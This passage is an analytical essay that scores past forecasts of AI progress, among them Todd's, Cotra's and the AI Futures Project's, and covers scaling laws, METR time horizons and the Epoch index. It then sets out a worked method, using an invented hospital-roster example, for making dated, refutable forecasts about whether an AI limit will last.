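Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, published an article in March 2025 arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company hype. In October 2026, he compared that article, the predictions he had made in August 2025 as a member of a forecasting panel, and other people's forecasts with the latest figures in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). His results include the following.

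| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
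| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and in his view only slightly. Developments they predicted in six months tended to take six to 18 months. That is a delay of at most a year, but if the same ratio held for a five-year forecast, the development could take 15 years.

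Todd's errors, like other forecasters', were mostly underestimates of how fast AI would progress. Three of his five formal forecasts were within the range he had given, and the other two were much too slow. He thinks his median revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high. By his rough count, about three of the less formal predictions in his article are on track and three or four were too slow. He chose which forecasts to review, and they all cover one period of unusually fast progress.

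The largest errors concerned original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. A year later, the typical expert was more optimistic but still expected far slower progress than occurred. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

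Todd had given this a 7% chance by December 2027. He had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas. Many people shared this belief about a limit. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make this kind of progress, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence published a forecast for software tasks alongside those for the ten tasks described earlier. Ajeya Cotra, who made the forecasts, works at METR, which measures a model's time horizon. This is roughly how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest time horizon in January was about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance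 of more than about 40.

In February METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, and in March it lowered the figure to about 12 after correcting a bug in its calculations. This was only half Cotra's median forecast, but ten months remained, and in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she already considered that forecast much too conservative. She now expected more than 100 hours by December. She had based her original forecast on the rule of thumb that time horizons double about twice a year, roughly the average since 2019. In 2025 they had doubled about every three and a half months, and continuing at that pace would have given 54 hours.

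Cotra's revised forecast may be impossible to score. METR's range for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of its test tasks were long enough to make the model fail. Cotra doubted that her colleagues could create harder tasks fast enough. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

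Her ten other tasks came in pairs, an easier one with about an 80% chance of success by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If those odds were right, AI systems should manage about five of the ten by December, so the two clear successes by mid-August don't by themselves show that she was too cautious. Based on how close AI systems were to completing the others, Planned Obsolescence estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Progress was well ahead of schedule in mathematics, somewhat ahead in games, and roughly on schedule in logistics and video.

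### Forecasts that were too fast

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they could not do most of that work.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures, so a program could match them at reading scans without being able to do their job. Although Hinton was predicting success, his original statement was too broad in the same way as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis".

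In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. None did, and he made similar promises almost every year until 2025. In 2020, however, Waymo was already carrying paying passengers without a driver in a part of Phoenix it had mapped in detail. The claim that cars can drive themselves was true of Waymo's cars in that area, but an ordinary owner's car could not drive itself wherever its owner wanted to go.

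Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this forecast as false. Even if Amodei meant only code at Anthropic, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) doubted a month after the deadline that it had come true. In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise US unemployment to between 10% and 20% in one to five years. Todd reports no large effect on employment or GDP by October 2026, so the early end of that range was wrong, but the forecast runs until 2030. Anthropic also expected systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, a forecast quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* It has only a few months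 left.

More cautious people have also overestimated progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls finding good arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but they were still at about two hours that November. The review that marked Amodei's forecast as false also marked one by Marcus as correct. Marcus had predicted that no single system would do more than four of a list of demanding tasks by the end of 2025.

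### Errors about ability and errors about use

Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do. A forecast can also fail because people don't use a system that works, or because using it changes less than expected. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of Metaculus forecasts showing that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of AI publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. These findings partly fit the view that forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how much the world will change.

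Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median forecasts of 421 people with the results. Its findings fit this pattern less well.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
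| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters were roughly right about most of the benchmarks, but they underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. They were an unusual group, since half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected such machines at a later date did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected them sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found no link in its tournament between accuracy on short-term questions and views about long-term risk. Accuracy over one year is therefore weak evidence about whose view of the next 20 years is right.

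Someone who predicted in 2016 that hospitals would still employ radiologists in 2026 was right, but this doesn't show that they had found a limit on what AI can do with a scan. Law, cost and habit can keep people doing a job long after an AI system could do much of it. Similarly, a product's revenue shows that customers want it, which is only indirect evidence of any particular ability.

### The AI Futures Project changes its mind twice

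In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The project's forecasters have published their estimates regularly, so readers can see how the estimates changed. The table gives the medians of two forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. A median is the date by which the forecaster gave the milestone a 50% chance of arriving.

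| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | The same | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | A company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | The same | November 2027 | January 2030 |
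| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

During 2025 both men moved their dates later, partly because a new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the new model assumed AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland complains that several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the year the group once considered most likely, 2027, with its new median. The group's old median was already later than 2027.

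The dates then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes this to faster growth in time horizons and the quality of Claude Opus 4.6. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two forecasting methods and moved the dates only slightly. The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given this less than a 4% chance.

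The last row of the table is for a harder milestone than the software engineering rows, so the dates are not directly comparable. Since August, the forecasts have also been conditional on no government or company deliberately slowing development. A median also doesn't show how unsure a forecaster is. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to replace software engineers by June 2027, and a 10% chance that it would not be able to until after October 2070.

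*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August 2026, the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. Todd still considers the scenario one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the scenario's largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, although the group now doubts that it chose a good measure of this.

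### What 76% of researchers doubted

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report that included a survey of 475 AI researchers. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. About 67% of respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies.

People often cite this figure as evidence of a limit, but its scope depends on what respondents took "current approaches" to mean. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), the panel behind the report worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025. During that period, OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 the following January, so respondents could reasonably have had quite different approaches in mind.

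| What "scaling current approaches" could mean | What would then count as a new approach |
|---|---|
| Larger models and more text | Reinforcement learning for long reasoning |
| The above, plus more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer | A model that keeps learning after its release |
| Deep learning of any kind | A system that combines neural networks with symbolic rules |

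A researcher who answered "very unlikely" with the first row in mind could still expect AGI from reasoning models within a few years. Someone with the last row in mind was making a much stronger claim. Over 60% of respondents saw a role for symbolic methods in any system that approaches human reasoning. Many may therefore have meant something close to the stronger claim, but the 76% figure doesn't show how many.

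The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, replaced "current approaches" with "language models". The new phrase excludes current systems that don't use language but includes future language models built with new methods. Neither phrase covers AI in general. A respondent who doubted that scaling was enough might still have expected a new idea to arrive soon.

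The survey result also can't be scored like the forecasts above, because "unlikely to achieve AGI" has no date. It records expert opinion at a time when, according to the December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics until about 2054. AI systems have since solved such problems, and that error is a reason to give less weight to researchers' confidence about limits. It doesn't refute what they said about scaling, because those systems had developed well beyond the approaches of 2024.

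### What a record of underestimation supports

Since 2021, most scored forecasts of AI benchmarks have been too low, often by a lot. This is a good reason to distrust very low odds on a measurable AI milestone, especially from people who have not followed the field closely, and a reason to give wider ranges with more room at the top. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups already raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, so anyone who adds a correction to these newer forecasts may be correcting the same mistake twice.

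Most of these errors were about timing. The Hypermind forecasters expected models to improve steadily at competition mathematics and were wrong only about the speed. Their error is therefore little evidence about claims that a certain kind of system will never do something, and no evidence about the theorems on transformers that answer in a single pass, which hold regardless of how accurate forecasts are.

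Suppose forecasters consider 100 things that AI can't do and expect it to manage 20 of them within five years, but it manages 40. That record would justify raising the estimated chance that a randomly chosen limit will be overcome from 20% to 40%. But 60 of the limits would still hold, and no one could tell from the record which ones. People also write real forecasting questions about things they can measure, such as test scores, and developers tend to improve fastest on what they can measure, so the questions aren't a random sample of limits.

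A forecaster has to know something about the cause of a particular limit to judge it. In January 2026 Cotra gave AI about a 20% chance of writing a paper for a top mathematics journal and the same chance of organising a wedding for 100 guests. By August AI had done the mathematics for such a paper but was nowhere near organising the wedding. Raising her wedding forecast because she had underestimated AI at mathematics would have made it less accurate.

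## Using trends to forecast whether a limit will last

A single test score can't show whether a limit is weakening. Suppose this year's models correctly complete 10% of the tax returns in one test and 10% of the seating plans in another. If last year's models completed 3% of the tax returns and 10% of the seating plans, only the tax score is rising, so a forecaster should expect next year's models to do better on the tax returns than on the seating plans.

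A trend combines the effects of everything developers changed between one model and the next, so it doesn't explain a failure. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that equally useful changes will keep coming.

Trends in percentages are awkward to extend because percentages stop at 100. Forecasters often convert a success rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and extend the trend in those instead. A score of 10% has log-odds of about −2.2, 50% has 0 and 90% has 2.2. The same gain in log-odds raises a score much more near 50% than near 0% or 100%.

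### Scaling laws for prediction loss

The smoothest trends in AI concern prediction loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along a regular curve as models get more weights, training text and computing power. Some of their curves held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

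L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is their estimate of the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text became. Other researchers later refitted the data and got somewhat different constants. The last column of the table converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the right token.

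| Weights | Training tokens | Loss from the formula | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.99 | 14% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 14% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 16% |

The top two rows match two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights as Gopher but was trained on far more text, and it predicted text better. The model in the bottom row would take about 100 times as much computing power to train as Chinchilla.

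Scaling laws forecast loss well. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. But loss averages over every token in a text, and few of those tokens depend on any particular ability. So a forecast that the typical probability a model gives the correct next token will rise from 14% to 16% doesn't show whether the model will be able to plan a wedding.

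A smooth improvement can also produce a steep rise in a test score, because errors compound over a long answer, as they did on the Tower of Hanoi. If a model's accuracy on each digit of a ten-digit answer rises from 80% to 99%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 11% to 90%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring like this explains why many abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models.

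When a trend has held over six orders of magnitude, Carlini isn't sure whether the burden of proof is on the person who expects it to hold for three more or the person who doubts it. The doubter has more to explain when the trend is in prediction loss, but forecasters rarely have data spanning anything like that range for a particular task. The laws above also describe only pre-training, not the reinforcement learning and tools behind many recent gains.

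### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, which Cotra used for her forecasts, expresses ability in hours of human work. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
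2. An AI agent makes six separate attempts at each task.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A time horizon of two hours doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours, or that it can do every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent with a long horizon can therefore still fail consistently at a particular short task.

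The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and possibly every four months from 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth in these domains, but the length of the horizons differed a great deal.

The newest time-horizon estimates are hard to interpret. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In January, METR (2026) had measured how long humans took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable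 Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The estimated horizons rose by 28% to 47% once the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

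But doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who sees the horizon grow quickly over an easy range could wrongly expect it to grow as quickly over a harder one.

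### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Gringras and Salahshoor used to measure how far papers lag behind the frontier, covers many benchmarks. Epoch AI fitted two lines to the scores of record-setting models. The line for models without reasoning steps, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises 6 points a year. The line for reasoning models since September 2024 rises 14 points a year.

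In data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, had the highest score, at 162.5. No model released in July or August beat it, though Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came within two points. If the trend continues, the frontier will reach about 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model.

The change of slope shows how badly an extrapolation can fail. Extending the line for models without reasoning steps to June 2026 gives a score of about 144. The actual record is about 19 points higher, a gap of more than one and a half generations at the roughly 12 points per generation that Gringras and Salahshoor describe. GPT-4.5, the last model on that line, scored 137.6, and Carlini took its small improvement over GPT-4 as a possible sign of a plateau. Progress from larger pre-trained models was slow, but the reasoning model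 o1, which used a different method, had already reached 142.7 two months earlier.

Trends can also change speed for reasons nobody has established. METR thought AI had likely caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic but had no decisive evidence of this, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

The index is a poor guide to any single task. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI cautioned that the acceleration it had found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and may not extend to other work. A more basic objection, from Lewis's *General capability* (2026), is that nobody has shown that one point on a capability scale is always the same amount of improvement, as one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on a temperature scale. So gains of 14 points a year against 6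 are good evidence that scores rose faster, but they don't show that ability grew 2.3 times as fast.

The index is more useful for judging how persistent a limit is. The frontier score rose about 26 points between o1-mini in September 2024 and Fable 5. If the score on some task stayed flat over that period, general progress hasn't improved it, and a forecaster would need a specific reason to expect that the next 14 points will.

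### Sudden surges or a gradual rise

A score of 10% could come early in a decade of steady improvement, or shortly before near-complete success. According to MIT FutureTech's April 2026 announcement, *New MIT research overturns prior view*, workers could be caught unprepared if AI goes from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years, as METR's results suggest for some tasks.

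In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, the study behind the announcement, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens across ordinary office work. The figures here come from their July revision. They started with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to pick out those where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. Their 12,078 written examples covered 6,648 of these tasks. For each example, five of 41 models each wrote an answer of up to 700 words. People with experience of the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9, giving more than 60,000 ratings. A rating of 7 or above counted as a success and meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

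Models succeeded 60% of the time, matched an average worker 49.7% of the time and did better than one 27% of the time. Longer tasks were only slightly harder. When a task took people ten times as long, the log-odds of success fell by 0.27, lowering a 60% success rate to about 53%. Mertens and colleagues calculated a fall of 1.08 in METR's data, which would lower a 60% success rate to about 34%.

The slope matters because it determines how much a longer horizon improves a model's success on tasks of a fixed length. If success hardly depends on length, even a doubled horizon raises the success rate only slightly. In the MIT data, the task length that models could handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's horizon. Yet between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose only from 60% to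 just over 70%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

Their numbers allow a rough comparison of how much warning a 10% score would give. Multiplying the doublings per year by the slope gives a yearly log-odds gain of about 0.36 for the MIT tasks and about 0.98 for METR's tasks, with a doubling every four months for the latter.

| Years from now | Score if progress is like that on the MIT tasks | Score if progress is like that on METR's tasks |
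|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 23% |
| 3 | 25% | 67% |
| 5 | 40% | 94% |

On the gradual path, someone who retests every year would see the score rise slowly for a long time before most attempts succeed. On the steeper path, a three-year-old test result could be the opposite of what the same test would show now. Combining many models in one calculation can make a slope look flatter than it is for any one model, so the actual rise on METR's tasks could be even faster.

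The MIT column extrapolates beyond most of the data. Most of the tasks had success rates between 44% and 67%, and nobody knows whether a task that starts at 10% would follow the same path. A gradual average can also conceal sudden changes. If 100 tasks each jumped from complete failure to complete success in a different month, the average would rise smoothly by one point a month, but a worker whose job consists of three of those tasks could still be surprised. Because five models tried each example, the study shows a smooth rise across the whole collection but can't show how success on any single task changed.

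Mertens and colleagues checked whether METR's very short tasks explained the difference between the two sets of results, but removing them only reduced the slope from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in people's estimates of task length would have to be implausibly large to explain it. The researchers suspect that the type of task matters more. METR mostly uses tasks with a definite right answer, such as finding a bug, whereas a manager can accept many versions of a memo. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, a forecaster should expect less warning before a failure disappears on a task that has one exact answer.

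The study also found that larger models did better mainly on short tasks, while newer models improved by about the same amount at every task length. So if a model fails at a long task, trying the task on a model released a year later is a better test of whether the failure will last than trying it on a bigger model from the same year.

Extending the trend to 2030 gives success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks. Mertens and colleagues treat this as a fast scenario, because growth in computing power may slow. The projection also covers only work that fits in a single prompt and a short answer, and that doesn't require opening files or talking to coworkers.

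### Where extrapolation breaks

A benchmark stops being informative when models pass nearly all of it. Small choices in the analysis can then change the result a lot. For example, the March 2026 bug fix that lowered Opus 4.6's horizon cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed older models' horizons less (METR, 2026).

The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale, where it matters more for claims about limits. If a model fails all 50 questions in a test, its true success rate could be as high as about 6%. A later model with a true rate of 3% would have a better than one in five chance of failing all 50 too. The two scores of zero would look like a flat trend even if the true success rate had grown tenfold. Researchers can avoid this by adding easier versions of the task or giving credit for each completed step.

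The choice of tasks can make a trend look more general than it is. For years, METR's suite consisted mainly of self-contained software tasks that a computer could score. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. A forecaster who applied the software trend to research judgement would have expected better results.

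*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. If the benchmark and internal horizons grew at the same rate, OpenAI's internal horizon would trail by about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. But Naam also finds that it grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts, and the gap will widen if that continues. Five months is a short period, though, and real research tasks are harder to time than benchmark ones.

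Some trends even reverse. In 2022 researchers offered prizes for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, and selected 11 winners. One of them, Hindsight Neglect, describes a bet and asks whether the person was right to take it. Someone might take a bet with a 90% chance of losing $900 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and win. Taking the bet was still a mistake, but larger models were more likely to judge it by the outcome.

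Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tried the 11 tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computing power. Scores kept falling on four tasks, rose throughout on one, and fell and then rose again on six. They suggested that such tasks contain an easier, misleading task. On this account, small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the easier one, such as checking whether the person won, and so get the answer wrong. Larger models can ignore the easier task. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4 had reversed the decline on Hindsight Neglect.

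A forecaster who extended the falling scores would have predicted the wrong direction on more than half of these tasks. Assuming that every fall would reverse would also have been a mistake, because scores on the other four didn't recover, at least for the models Wei and colleagues tested. The curves alone didn't show which falls would reverse. An explanation of the errors is a better guide, because a model that is wrong in a consistent way may have learned more than one that guesses.

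### From an observed failure to a dated forecast

These problems are reasons to combine a trend with an argument about the cause of the failure. One procedure has six steps.

1. Name the system that failed and its configuration, including the date, the tools and the reasoning setting.
2. State the proposed cause.
3. Decide whether successors will share that cause.
4. Find the trend on the same task, or on the closest task with a record.
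5. Give a probability that a specified kind of system will reach a specified score by a specified date.
6. Name the result that would change the probability, and say by how much.

The third step is to separate structural limits from contingent ones. If a theorem applies to every successor the forecast covers, the forecast probability that those successors will fail should be close to 100%, and the trend hardly matters. Usually the forecaster has only a plausible cause for the limit and has to assign it a probability.

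For the fourth step, the easiest trend to find may not be the right one. Lifland and colleagues wanted to forecast when AI could replace a company's software engineers. Time horizons didn't work well for this, because nobody knows how long a horizon such a system would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI, because it is clearer what value would count as replacement.

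In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that engineers worked twice as fast with AI, that the excess (the speed-up minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that a speed-up of about 20 times would correspond to full replacement. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. That date depends heavily on the starting speed-up, which researchers disagree about. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought the figure was too low. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would make the date about a year later.

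### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. In December 2026 an AI agent reads a week's emails from the nurses on a hospital ward and drafts the staff roster. The ward manager accepts 20 of 200 drafts without changes, so the agent scores 10%. Results from earlier models suggest that the log-odds of success rise by 1.5 a year. That is faster than the rate in either column of the table of warning times, but slower than on the MATH test, where the log-odds rose by about 2.6 in the ten months to June 2022.

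The forecaster considers two explanations for the failures. The agent may lose track of early requests as it reads later ones, which is a contingent limit that better training could remove. Alternatively, the drafts may fail because of facts that nobody puts in the emails, such as which nurses refuse to work together. In that case, nine weeks in ten can't be planned from the emails alone, and the limit is structural for any system given only the emails. The past rise fits both explanations, since the score may have only recently reached its ceiling. The forecaster gives the structural explanation a 25% chance.

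| Date | Score if the trend continues | Score if the limit is structural | Average, weighted 75% to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| December 2027 | 33% | 10% | 27% |
| December 2028 | 69% | 10% | 54% |
| December 2029 | 91% | 10% | 71% |

The 71% is an average, and neither explanation predicts it. The score in 2029 should be close to either 91% or 10%, so a hospital planning for an agent that gets seven rosters in ten right would be planning for an unlikely outcome. A more useful forecast is that there is a 75% chance that, by December 2029, an agent with access only to the emails will have more than half its drafts accepted.

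The slope is also uncertain. If the log-odds rise by 0.75 a year instead of 1.5, the score without a structural limit reaches only 51% after three years, and the weighted average falls to 41%. A real forecast would give weight to several slopes.

Before the year begins, the forecaster also states how a retest would change the odds. If the limit is structural, the chance of a flat score after one year is 0.9. It isn't 1, because a new model might do slightly better by luck or by guessing who dislikes whom. If the trend is right, the chance of a flat score is 0.1, because companies might release no better model that year, or the testers might set one up badly. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a structural limit after a flat year:

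(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.225 / 0.300 = 75%.

One year of flat scores therefore reverses the forecaster's opinion. If the score instead rises as expected, the same calculation lowers the probability of a structural limit from 25% to about 4%.

To learn something without waiting a year, the hospital could give the same emails to experienced managers from other hospitals. If they also produce an acceptable roster only one time in ten, the missing information is probably the cause, in which case a better model won't help. Someone would have to write down the facts the emails leave out, and the forecast would then be about a different configuration.

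### "Later systems will fix it"

Critics can fairly object that this reasoning lets defenders of AI excuse any failure. Defenders can promise that a later system will succeed without saying when, the kind of promise Collins and Thorne joke about, and no test of a current system can refute it.

A dated forecast that states what result would refute it removes that excuse. In the roster example, the defender has agreed in advance that a flat year raises the chance of a structural limit to 75%. A second flat year, with the same probabilities, raises it to 96%. The defender can still say that progress was slower than expected, but only as far as the original forecast gave weight to a slower trend. The test also has to stay fixed, including the budget for running it. Otherwise a defender could claim success after spending thousands of dollars on one roster, and a critic could add harder rosters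 each year.

Carlini gives an example of stating a hopeful view together with what would count against it. In March 2025 he described a future in which language models help to train much better successors. He added that if no paper or product had shown how to do this within a year or two, he would become much more sceptical.

Critics should give the same details. The prediction "later systems will fail too" can't be refuted either if it has no date. In the roster example, a rise to 33% should lower the critic's confidence as much as a flat year lowers the defender's. A critic who expects the failure to last for ever can still say what score would surprise them next year.

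### Buying a system now and making policy for later

Which systems a claim needs to cover depends on which systems the decision will affect. A hospital deciding whether to use the roster agent this month needs the 10% score, measured on its own rosters in the configuration it would buy. The improvement expected by 2029 is no reason to rely on the agent now, because nurses need correct rosters now. The trend matters for other terms of the purchase, such as the length of the contract and how often to retest. If the supplier replaces the model, the old score no longer applies, and the new model may do better or worse.

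A health ministry deciding how many roster managers to train over the next ten years needs the whole forecast, including the 25% chance that the agents never improve. Today's score describes only the first of the systems those managers will work alongside. The ministry also needs to ask whether hospitals would adopt a better agent. Mertens and colleagues stress that they measured ability, and that cost, regulation and the work of supplying the right information could all delay adoption.

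Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. They think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically. A single forecast can't settle which will happen, but a policy can specify different actions for different results. The ministry could keep training managers as usual and review the programme if any available agent scores above 30% on a yearly retest. The faster the progress, the earlier the review has to be triggered. At the rate in the roster example, the score rises from 33% to 69% in a year, so a ministry that needs two years to change its training programme would have to set the trigger below 30%.

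Elicitation should match the decision too. The hospital should test the agent as its own staff would use it, with ordinary prompts and an ordinary budget, and a failure under those conditions is enough reason not to buy. A government worried about a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, should test with the best tools and prompts it can find, because a determined attacker may use them. A failure under ordinary conditions would give the government little reassurance, even about models that are already available.
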